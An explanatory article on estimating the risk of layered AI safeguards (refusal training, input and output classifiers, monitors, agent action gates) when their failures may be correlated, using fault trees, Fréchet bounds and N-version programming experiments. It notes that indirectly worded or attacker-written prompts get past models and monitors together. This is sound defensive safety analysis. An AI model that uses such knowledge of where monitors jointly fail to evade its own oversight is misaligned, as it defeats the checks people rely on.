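# Bounding system risk when dependence between safeguards is unknown

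## How safeguards combine and what it means for them to fail together

A safeguard stack is the set of protective layers around an AI system. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, run one classifier over user inputs and another over the model's outputs, and pay people to review the conversations that look worst. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), part of the International AI Safety Report, calls this strategy defence-in-depth and argues that when one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed. Whether they do depends on how often the layers fail on the same occasions. Developers tend not to know this because they mostly test layers one at a time.

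The example stack is an invented system with three layers. Refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests, an input classifier misses 5% and an output classifier misses 2%. A user gets harmful help only when all three miss the same request. Multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10,000, but this assumes that the layers miss independently, and we can't tell from the three rates alone whether they do.

### What a failure rate counts

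A safeguard's failure rate is the probability that it misses a harmful case presented to it. Statisticians call this a marginal probability because it appears in the margin of a table like the one below.

A miss is easy to define when a layer can only pass or block an action, but harder when it has other options. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of gates that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them: one layer of 174 text-matching rules, and four language models acting as judges. Each gate could allow an action, warn, block, or send the action to a human for review. An action sent for review is a miss if nobody reads the queue in time. Of the 560 actions that one judge should have blocked, it sent 47 to review, and changing whether review counted as a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions. Two layers' miss rates are therefore comparable only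 if both use the same definition of a miss.

### Redundant and series arrangements

Safeguards are redundant when harm occurs only if all of them fail, and in series when the failure of any one is enough. Engineers show the difference in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted "top event" and works down to the component failures that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while under an OR gate one is enough. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the AND gate with an explosion that requires both a fuel spill in a closed space and a spark.

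The example stack is a single AND gate with three inputs. Deployed stacks often mix AND and OR gates, partly because running a strong classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, describes how Anthropic avoids this. A linear probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little compute, screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a stronger ensemble. A harmful exchange gets past that pair if the probe misses it *or* the ensemble clears it.

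Suppose somebody rewired the example stack in the same way, so that the output classifier ran only on requests that the input classifier had flagged, and a block needed both flags. If the output classifier misses 2% of what it receives, the pair lets through the 5% that the input classifier misses plus 2% of the remaining 95%. That makes 6.9%, which is more than either layer would let through alone.

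In return, the builder gets fewer false alarms, because the rewired pair blocks a harmless request only if both classifiers wrongly flag it. The pair is therefore a series arrangement for missed harm and a redundant one for wrongful blocking. In the original wiring, where any flag is enough to block, the reverse is true. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls the design "confirmation" when both stages must flag and "screening" when either flag suffices. Because the gates swap depending on the harm, an analyst has to draw a separate tree for each one.

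OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that family of models, describes a stack of safeguards whose fault tree has an OR gate inside an AND gate. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and a two-tier monitor checks its conversations. In the first tier, fast classifiers check whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity, and a flag from any one of them sends it to the second tier, where a reasoning model decides whether the answer is dangerous enough to block. Leaving aside a further system for higher-risk uses, a harmful answer gets through if the model complies AND either every first-tier classifier misses the topic OR the second-tier model clears the answer. Adding another first-tier classifier helps catch the topic but doesn't stop the second-tier model from clearing a harmful answer.

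### The number that the single rates leave free

This example uses only refusal training and the input classifier from the example stack, in its original wiring. We run 1,000 harmful requests past both and call the number that both miss *x*.

| | Input classifier misses | Input classifier catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal training misses** | *x* | 100 − *x* | 100 |
| **Refusal training catches** | 50 − *x* | 850 + *x* | 900 |
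| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Safeguards fail jointly when two or more of them miss the same case. If one layer misses 100 cases per thousand and another misses 50, those totals don't determine *x*, the number that both miss. If *x* is 5, then 95 cases get past only the first layer, 45 get past only the second, and both layers catch 855. If *x* is 30, those three numbers are 70, 20 and 880. Testing each layer separately would give miss rates of 10% and 5% either way, however large the test.

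Ferson and colleagues represent two events as shapes inside a square of area one. Each shape's area equals the probability of its event, and the shapes can be moved or deformed as long as their areas stay the same. The size of the overlap fully describes the dependence between the two events.

Overlap also matters in a series arrangement, where any one failure is enough to cause harm, but there it modestly reduces risk. If both layers miss *x* requests per thousand, the number missed by at least one layer is 100 + 50 − *x*, because adding the two totals counts the shared misses twice. Increasing *x* from 5 to 30 raises the output of an AND gate, where harm requires both layers to fail, from 5 to 30 per thousand. It lowers the output of an OR gate, which represents the series arrangement, from 145 to 120.

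With all three layers, the table has eight cells. The three rates and the grand total give four constraints, so four numbers remain free: the joint rate for each pair and the joint rate for all three layers.

### Independence, dependence and common causes

A conditional probability is the rate of one event among the cases where another has happened. Here, it is the input classifier's miss rate among the cases that refusal training has missed, which is *x* out of 100.

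If *x* is 5, the conditional rate is 5%, the same as the classifier's failure rate over all requests. The safeguards are then independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails, and the joint failure rate equals the product of the single rates. If *x* is 30, the conditional rate is 30%, six times the ordinary one, and the safeguards show positive dependence. If *x* is 2, the classifier fails less often than usual on the requests that refusal training misses. This is negative dependence, which is desirable in a design.

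The conditional rate is also the right measure for deciding whether a second layer is worth adding. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the reduction in the miss rate as $p_1(1 - P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}))$, where $p_1$ is the first layer's failure rate. At *x* = 30, the reduction is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7 percentage points. Under independence it would be 9.5 points. Positive dependence reduces the benefit of layering, but the second layer still helps as long as it catches anything the first misses.

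Two of Yang's judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, about 1.1% of those actions would have got past both. In fact 5.2% did (29 of 560), so an action that got past one judge had roughly an even chance of getting past the other.

For three layers the rule extends by one step:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(R) \times P(I \mid R) \times P(O \mid R \text{ and } I)$$

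Here *R*, *I* and *O* are misses by refusal training, the input classifier and the output classifier. The first factor is 0.10. The other two are guaranteed to be 0.05 and 0.02 only if the three misses are mutually independent. Checking the layers in pairs does not establish this, because three events can be independent in pairs and still be dependent as a set.

Safeguards sometimes fail together because one layer's failure causes another's, as when an overheating component damages its neighbour. Often, though, they fail together because of a common cause, a single condition that makes several components fail. Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration and shared manufacture among the common causes in industrial plant, and note that such failures can often dominate random hardware faults.

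The wording of a request can cause AI safeguards to fail together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that models and their monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. A harmful request worded indirectly tends to get past both, even with no attacker involved.

In another invented example, a fifth of harmful requests are softly worded. Refusal training misses 40% of those and 2.5% of the rest, or 10% overall. The input classifier misses 21% and 1%, or 5% overall. If the two layers fail independently *within* each group, the joint failure rate is 0.2 × 0.40 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.017. So 17 requests per thousand get past both layers, instead of the 5 that independence across all requests would give. Neither layer influences the other and their individual miss rates are unchanged, but the joint rate is higher because both layers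 do worse on softly worded requests.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's behaviour on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This addresses one possible common cause of failure, shared training, but may leave others, such as the wording of a prompt, unchanged.

### Dependence between failures and dependence between estimates

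Nuclear risk analysts also worry about dependence between the estimates of failure rates, which is separate from whether safeguards fail on the same cases. EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, calls this state-of-knowledge correlation, and the regulator's guidance document NUREG-1855 calls it epistemic correlation. Suppose a developer scores both classifiers with the same automated grader, and the grader is too lenient. Both true failure rates are then higher than the developer thinks, so evidence that one estimate is too low suggests that the other is too, even though the classifiers might miss unrelated requests.

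Dependence between safeguards is easy to confuse with uncertainty about their miss rates, because both can make the product of the estimated rates too low. Suppose two classifiers share one unknown miss rate, equally likely to be 2% or 8%, and their misses are independent in either case. The joint rate is 0.04% in the first case and 0.64% in the second, so it averages 0.34%. Multiplying the average rates, 5% by 5%, gives only 0.25%. This gap comes entirely from not knowing the miss rate, and more testing of either classifier would close it, but more testing of each layer on its own would not reveal *x*.

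### Every rate belongs to a population of requests

The two-by-two table rests on the assumption that both layers faced the same 1,000 requests. This matters because a safeguard's failure rate depends on the requests it receives. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts in a test that drew on synthetic data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the model) and production traffic. In another test, it refused 10.3% of severe biology requests. OpenAI attributes the low refusal rate to the prompts, which attacker models had written to break earlier models. The same model's miss rate on the same subject was therefore about 6% in one test and about 90% in the other. Failure rates can also change without an attacker. The rule layer in Yang's stack missed 6.1% of the actions it should have blocked in one collection and 52.9% in another, which came from a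 domain that the rules did not target.

This makes published rates hard to combine. The GPT-5.6 card gives the 94.3% for the model and 94.8% for the monitor's overall recall on biology, the share of risky cases that it flags. OpenAI measured the monitor on a different mixture of data: borderline cases from production traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. Multiplying the miss rates of 5.7% and 5.2% to get 0.3% would therefore be wrong even if the two layers' misses were independent, because the result wouldn't describe any population that anyone tested.

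Each layer also affects which requests matter when measuring the others. A monitor matters only on requests that the model would answer, and Karne found that monitors catch a smaller share of those than of the requests the model refuses. Recall measured over all harmful requests therefore overstates how much the monitor adds. An output classifier has no harmful text to catch when the model refuses, so a tester has to decide whose answers to use. In the example stack, all three rates are measured over the same fixed set of harmful requests, and the output classifier is tested on a harmful answer to each.

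Once an attacker adapts to the defences, "the same request" stops being a clear idea, and Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people run together:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is whether an attacker can reach the same harmful goals past each defence, writing a fresh prompt for each.
- *Prompt-level co-failure* is whether two defences miss one and the same prompt. This is the *x* of the table.
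- *Assembled-stack residual* is what an attacker achieves against the whole pipeline.

Two defences can be vulnerable on all the same goals and still almost never miss the same prompt, if each is bypassed by tailored prompts that the other would catch. Neither the overlap in goals nor the overlap in missed prompts predicts how well the assembled pipeline will work, partly because a layer that rewrites a prompt changes what later layers receive.

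### Five ways to deal with the missing number

An analyst who knows each safeguard's failure rate can estimate the risk of the whole stack in five ways. The first is to assume the safeguards fail independently and multiply the rates. The second is to assume nothing about dependence and calculate the lowest and highest risk that any pattern of dependence allows; for events, these limits are the Fréchet bounds. The third is to narrow those bounds using partial knowledge, such as the sign of the dependence, its strength (often given as a phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no events), or data on pairs of safeguards. The fourth is to assign a level of dependence from expert judgement or a model of common causes. The fifth is to test the assembled stack instead of calculating its risk from the individual rates.

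## The case for multiplying failure rates

An analyst who assumes that safeguards fail independently can calculate the risk of a whole stack from the single rates. For redundant layers, the risk is the product of the failure rates. For layers in series, the analyst multiplies the success rates and subtracts the result from one:

$$P(\text{every layer fails}) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

$$P(\text{at least one layer fails}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

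For the example stack, the first formula gives 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001. If a single miss were enough to cause harm, the second formula would give 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.162.

### What the assumption buys

A developer usually has only the failure rate of each safeguard, and multiplying these rates gives one number for the whole stack without further testing. Testing the stack directly takes far more work. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calculates that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 requires about 46,000 tests without a failure, whereas a few hundred requests are enough for a rough estimate of one safeguard's 5% miss rate.

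Developers can also use the product to rank designs. In a redundant arrangement, halving any layer's failure rate halves the risk, so a developer should improve whichever layer is easiest to improve. In a series arrangement, the worst layer matters most. Halving the 10% rate in the example stack lowers the risk from 16.2% to 11.6%, while halving the 2% rate lowers it only to 15.4%. These rankings can be right even when the product is wrong, if it is wrong by a similar factor for every design compared.

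Assuming independence is fairly safe for series arrangements, because positive dependence lowers the true risk below 0.162. The serious objections concern redundant arrangements.

Hardware engineers have had success assuming that components fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) made the main argument against assuming this for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, but they call independence "a widely used and often successful model" for hardware. Hardware components fail mostly by wearing out, and each wears out separately. A developer can try to make safeguards fail independently too by building them from different data, models and methods.

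If safeguards still share a cause of failure, the developer can group requests by that cause, multiply the failure rates within each group and average the results, as in the earlier example of softly worded requests.

### How risk modellers multiply

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply probabilities to estimate the harm from AI-assisted attacks. They want figures that a regulator could compare with a limit, as US aviation regulators do with their ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They split an attack into steps, ask experts how likely each step is to succeed, and multiply the estimates along each path. If an attacker has several paths to the same goal, they assume that the paths succeed or fail independently and calculate the chance that at least one succeeds. Two paths with a 30% chance each would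 then give the attacker a 51% chance of success.

The experts estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying along a path applies the chain rule, which holds whether or not the steps are independent. The accuracy of the product depends on the experts actually accounting for those earlier successes. For example, attackers who have already broken into a network are probably more skilled than average, so an expert should give them better odds at the next step than attackers in general.

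Murray and colleagues do assume independence across paths, which probably overstates the risk. If skilled attackers tend to succeed on both paths, the chance that at least one path works is below the 51% implied by independence, and it is 30% if exactly the same attackers succeed on both.

They handle shared causes in two ways. They can add a cause such as attacker skill to the model as its own event, a "common parent" of every step it affects. And if two paths share a step, they calculate that step once instead of treating it as two separate events. They leave out copulas, functions that join separate probabilities with a chosen pattern of dependence, "for simplicity". They also estimate an attack's chance of success separately from the number of attackers, although they note that an attack more likely to succeed should attract more of them.

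Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Murray and colleagues review, also use conditional probabilities. They multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists by the probability that somebody misuses it if it exists, and by the probability that harm follows if somebody misuses it. A developer who has only the three rates of the example stack can't do the same, because the classifiers' rates are not conditional on earlier misses.

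### Why independently built layers still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that redundancy would make software more reliable, as it had done for hardware. Eckhardt and Lee modeled what would happen if the teams worked independently. In their model, no team copies another and no failure spreads between versions, but the versions still fail together.

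The model carries over directly to safeguards. Imagine all the layers that a developer might have built, and let θ(*x*) be the fraction of them that would miss request *x*. Littlewood and colleagues call θ the difficulty function. Now draw two of those layers at random. On any particular request the two draws are independent, so the chance that both layers miss it is θ(*x*)². The chance that both miss a randomly chosen request is the average of that square, written E[θ²], and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

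$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the error from multiplying them, and it is never negative. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the layers fail independently only if difficulty is constant across the requests that arrive.

Suppose that 10% of requests are hard, and that every layer misses half of the hard requests and none of the others. Each layer's failure rate is then 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. On a hard request, two layers both miss with probability 0.25, and three with probability 0.125. Multiplying those figures by the 10% of requests that are hard gives the true joint rates:

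| Layers | Product of the rates | True joint failure rate | True rate ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0125 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.00625 | 1,000 |

If one layer misses a request, the request is hard, so the next layer misses it half the time instead of one time in twenty. Each extra layer therefore halves the risk, but the product rule divides it by 20, so the rule underestimates the risk by a larger factor with each layer a developer adds.

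Multiplying failure rates can greatly underestimate how often layers fail together, even when each rate is low. If two layers miss only hard requests, the ratio of their joint failure rate to the product of their individual rates is one divided by the share of requests that are hard, regardless of what fraction of the hard requests the layers miss. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails with probability 0.0058. Two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the 0.0000336 obtained by squaring 0.0058.

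Sorting requests by difficulty would restore the product rule, but the analyst would have to know θ(*x*) for each request. Estimating it would require building many layers independently and running the same request past all of them, which Littlewood and colleagues think is unlikely to happen for a new system. Sorting by a visible feature, such as soft wording, removes only the part of the variance that the feature explains, because some softly worded requests will still be harder than others.

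### Designs that find different requests hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw every version from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the next. Refusal training and an output classifier are not that similar. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or test regimes. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

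$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If it is, the two layers fail together less often than independent layers would, so multiplying their failure rates gives a conservative estimate of the risk.

Suppose that each of two layers finds its own 10% of requests hard and misses half of them. If the two sets are identical, the joint failure rate is 0.025, as before. If they don't overlap, it is zero. It equals the product, 0.0025, when one in ten of the first layer's hard requests is also hard for the second, which is the same share as among all requests. A developer who multiplies the failure rates is therefore claiming that the first layer's hard requests are no harder than usual for the second, and one who hopes for a lower joint rate is claiming that they are easier than usual.

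There is little evidence that failures are negatively correlated. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. The calculation required dozens of programs, more than any ordinary project builds.

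It is easier to defend the weaker claim that two methods of equal average quality will, on average, fail together less often if their difficulty functions differ at all, even when their failures remain positively correlated. Littlewood and Miller show that when five redundant versions are built using three equally good methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

Equal quality matters because a very different second method may be so unreliable that pairing it with the best method is worse than using the best method twice. But two methods that are each less reliable than the best method may still make the best pair, because each catches what the other misses. Ranking designs by multiplying their failure rates would overlook that pair.

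### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

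Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent repeat. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

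Three or more programs failed together on 704 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number would have been less than one. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom can't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts mistakes of this kind, because some inputs are hard for most people.

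Redundancy still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed with probability 0.0007 and a majority vote among three failed with probability 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed with probability roughly 0.000001, more than 600 times less often than a single program. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

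### What the dispute settled

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, rejected the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that students working casually had written the programs, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. He and Lyu cited their own experiment with six versions in six languages, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

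In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as happened in their own experiment. They found no published test of independence in the UCLA work and no failure rates for the six versions. They also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

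The best evidence against the critics came from a larger experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group led by Eckhardt that included Kelly studied 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one UCLA favoured. According to Knight and Leveson, this group also had to reject independence.

Knight and Leveson were right that separate development does not justify multiplying failure rates. They never said that redundancy was useless, and they limited their conclusion to the one program they had tested. They left open how much a new project would gain from diversity and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. For the most demanding uses, experiments may never justify assuming independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software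 Reliability*, argue that nobody can test this assumption at the reliability such software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

AI has since made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the test in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models in three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the coding systems.

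Voting helped most when only one program failed. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, but the worst group of three failed on only 419, because two correct programs outvote one with an unusual fault. At least two programs in the group failed on each of those 419 inputs.

Programs written by different models fail more independently than programs written by a single model, though their failures are still not very close to independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and measured the gain from a three-way vote as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. Groups from a single model achieved 27% of the expected gain, and mixed groups achieved 44%. The least correlated pair of models reached 59%. Varying the prompt made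 almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases such as maximum-size inputs.

Voting fails more easily than a stack of redundant safeguards, because two faulty programs can outvote a correct one, while any layer in the stack can block a request by flagging it.

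## The case for bounds that hold under any dependence

Without assuming independence, an analyst can't determine how often the layers of a stack fail together from their individual failure rates, but can use those rates to rule out some values.

### What the rates rule out

The table for refusal training and the input classifier had one free number, *x*, the requests per thousand that both layers miss. No cell can be negative, so *x* is at least 0. It is also at most 50, because 50 − *x* requests get past the input classifier but not refusal training. Every value in between gives a valid table. So between 0% and 5% of harmful requests get past both layers, whatever the reason for the misses.

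The same reasoning works for any two events *A* and *B* with probabilities *a* and *b*, and gives the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

$$\max(a, b) \;\le\; P(A \text{ or } B) \;\le\; \min(1,\; a+b)$$

Two events can't happen together more often than either one happens, which gives the upper bound for AND. The lower bound follows from the identity P(*A* or *B*) = *a* + *b* − P(*A* and *B*). Since P(*A* or *B*) is at most 1, P(*A* and *B*) is at least *a* + *b* − 1, and like any probability it is at least 0. Putting the AND bounds into this identity gives the OR bounds. Subtracting the largest possible overlap from *a* + *b* gives the lower bound, which is the larger of the two probabilities. Subtracting the smallest gives the upper bound, which is *a* + *b*, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

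Nobody can tighten these bounds without more information, because some pattern of failures reaches each of them. Suppose the 50 requests that the input classifier misses are all among the 100 that refusal training misses. Then 50 requests get past both layers, the most possible, and 100 get past at least one, the fewest possible. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, no request gets past both layers and 150 get past at least one.

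Ferson and colleagues call the nested pattern "perfect" dependence and the pattern with the least overlap "opposite" dependence. Even under opposite dependence, two events that each happen more than half the time must sometimes coincide. If an attacker's prompts got past one layer 90% of the time and past another 60% of the time, at least half of them would get past both.

For *n* layers with failure rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the bounds become

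$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_1+\cdots+p_n-(n-1)\bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{every layer fails}) \;\le\; \min(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

$$\max(p_1,\dots,p_n) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one layer fails}) \;\le\; \min(1,\; p_1+\cdots+p_n)$$

The lower bound on the failure probability of a redundant system with *n* layers is above zero only when the layers' average failure rate exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, which is two-thirds for three layers. If each layer usually works, the bound is therefore zero, so based on the failure rates alone, the layers together could catch everything.

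George Boole knew at least the AND bounds by 1854. In 1935, Maurice Fréchet proved that both pairs of bounds hold under every possible dependence and are the best available without information about the dependence. Theodore Hailperin later used linear programming to find the tightest bounds for any combination of ANDs, ORs and NOTs (Salako, 2025, *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*).

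### Claiming only what the evidence implies

Ferson and colleagues argue that an analyst should report the whole interval unless evidence justifies a narrower one. A wide interval reflects how little the analyst knows, and they call shrinking it by calculation alone "wishful thinking". They cite Williamson, who conceded in 1989 that such bounds can quickly become loose, but saw this as a warning against "assuming independence in order to obtain a unique value" rather than a fault in the bounds. Ferson and colleagues conclude that analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default, because assuming independence without justification can make a system look safer than it is.

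The evidence that would justify a narrower interval is often hard to get. In *Failure Analysis of a Complex System Based on Partial Information About Subsystems*, Kreinovich, Jacob and colleagues describe this problem in aircraft maintenance. Flying near a thunderstorm can disable several electronic components at once, so their failures aren't independent. But important components fail so rarely that engineers can barely estimate their individual failure rates, and double failures are even rarer, which makes the correlation harder still to estimate.

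Some recent proposals for AI take a similar position. *SAGE* (2026), a design for guardrails on generative AI, proves that the joint miss rate of its layers can't exceed the miss rate of any single layer, and multiplies their miss rates only where the layers are independent. It calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, includes bounds for dependence and credits a safeguard only when evidence shows that it works under realistic failure.

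An interval is often enough for a developer to make a decision. The bounds for the example stack are 0 and 2%. If the developer tolerates 3% of harmful requests getting through, the stack passes under any dependence, and nobody needs to study joint failures. If the limit is 0.1%, the three rates aren't enough to decide whether the stack passes, and the developer has to learn something about dependence or improve a layer. Multiplying the rates would have given 0.01% and hidden the fact that the decision relied on assuming the layers fail independently.

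The upper bound for a redundant arrangement also requires little data. Every request that gets past the whole example stack gets past the output classifier, so the 2% limit would hold even if the other two failure rates were wrong or unknown. The limit does depend on the output classifier's failure rate being right for the requests that actually arrive. More generally, Ferson and colleagues say that such bounds are certain to contain the true risk only if the inputs are correct and the fault tree accurately describes the system.

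### Why ignorance costs more when layers are redundant

Here are the bounds for the example stack in both arrangements:

| | Lowest possible risk | Risk under independence | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Redundant** (harm needs all three misses) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| **Series** (one miss is enough) | 0.10 | 0.162 | 0.17 |

The interval is wider for the series arrangement (0.07) than for the redundant one (0.02). But the worst case for the redundant arrangement is 200 times the estimate that assumes independence, while the worst case for the series arrangement is only 5% above the corresponding estimate. For a developer with a low risk target, the factor of 200 matters more than the width of the interval.

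The difference comes from how each calculation uses the overlap between failures. In a redundant arrangement, the risk is the overlap itself. If failures are independent, the overlap is tiny, because each layer is assumed to catch nearly everything the last one missed. If they are nested, it is as large as the smallest failure rate. In a series arrangement, the risk is the sum of the failure rates minus the overlap. When failures are rare, the overlap under independence is already so small that eliminating it hardly raises the risk.

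For *n* redundant layers that each fail with probability *p*, the worst case is *p* and the product is *p* to the power *n*, so the ratio between them is

$$\frac{p}{p^n} = p^{-(n-1)}$$

The ratio grows with each added layer and is larger when the layers miss fewer requests. Two layers that each miss 10% of requests have a ratio of 10, and two that each miss 1% have a ratio of 100. For layers that each miss 5%, the ratio is 20 for two layers, 400 for three and 8,000 for four. In the worst case, an extreme version of the earlier example of hard requests, the same 5% of requests get past every layer and every layer catches the rest.

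*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much a risk estimate can depend on assuming that safeguards fail independently. It compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a set of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If harm requires all the weaker techniques to fail, and they fail independently, it puts the risk at 0.0000000001, which corresponds to ten techniques. In the worst case, all ten fail together 10% of the time. The risk is then a billion times the estimate under independence and ten times that of the single technique.

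The worst case also changes which improvements seem worthwhile. Halving the failure rate of refusal training would halve the product, but the worst case would still be the output classifier's 2%. Adding a fourth layer that misses 5% wouldn't lower the worst case either. The new layer will probably catch at least a few extra requests, but its failure rate isn't evidence of that, because the rate would be the same if the layer caught only requests that the others already caught.

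In a series arrangement, the worst-case risk is at most about 1.58 times the risk under independence, however many components there are. The worst case is the smaller of 1 and *s*, the sum of the failure rates. Since 1 − *p* is at most *e*⁻ᵖ for each failure rate *p*, the risk under independence is at least 1 − *e*⁻ˢ, which is always at least 63% of the worst case.

A bound that holds under any dependence can be close to the estimate that assumes independence. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical care robot that is safe if three layers all work, which they do with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The probability that the robot is safe is at least 0.770 under any dependence between the layers, and multiplying the three probabilities, which assumes independence, gives 0.787.

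However, the same gap can look much larger in terms of how often the system works. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, study chains of AI agents in which every agent must succeed, and call the Fréchet bounds "sharp and frequently vacuous". Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time would all succeed together 32% of the time if they were independent. With no assumption about dependence, the guaranteed success rate is zero, because the four failure rates add up to 100%. The worst-case failure rate is less than half again as high as the rate under independence (100% against 68%), but the analyst can no longer promise that the chain ever works. In a series arrangement, not knowing the dependence therefore matters little only if failures are rare enough that their probabilities add up to well below 1.

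### When two of the three layers must fail

A developer who wants fewer false alarms might block a request only if at least two layers of the example stack flag it. A harmful request then gets through when at least two layers miss it. The Fréchet bounds for AND and OR gates don't apply directly to this failure condition because it is neither kind of gate.

Salako gives the tightest bounds for the probability that at least *k* of *n* events happen. With the failure rates in increasing order, the upper bound is

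$$\min\left\{\frac{p_1+\cdots+p_{n-r}}{k-r},\; 1\right\}$$

Here *r* is the number of layers whose failure rates are so high that, in the worst case, they miss every request that counts towards the total. If no layer dominates, *r* is zero, and the worst case spreads the misses so that exactly *k* layers miss each of these requests. If some layers miss far more than the rest, some of their misses can't be matched with misses by other layers, so the other layers' misses limit the total.

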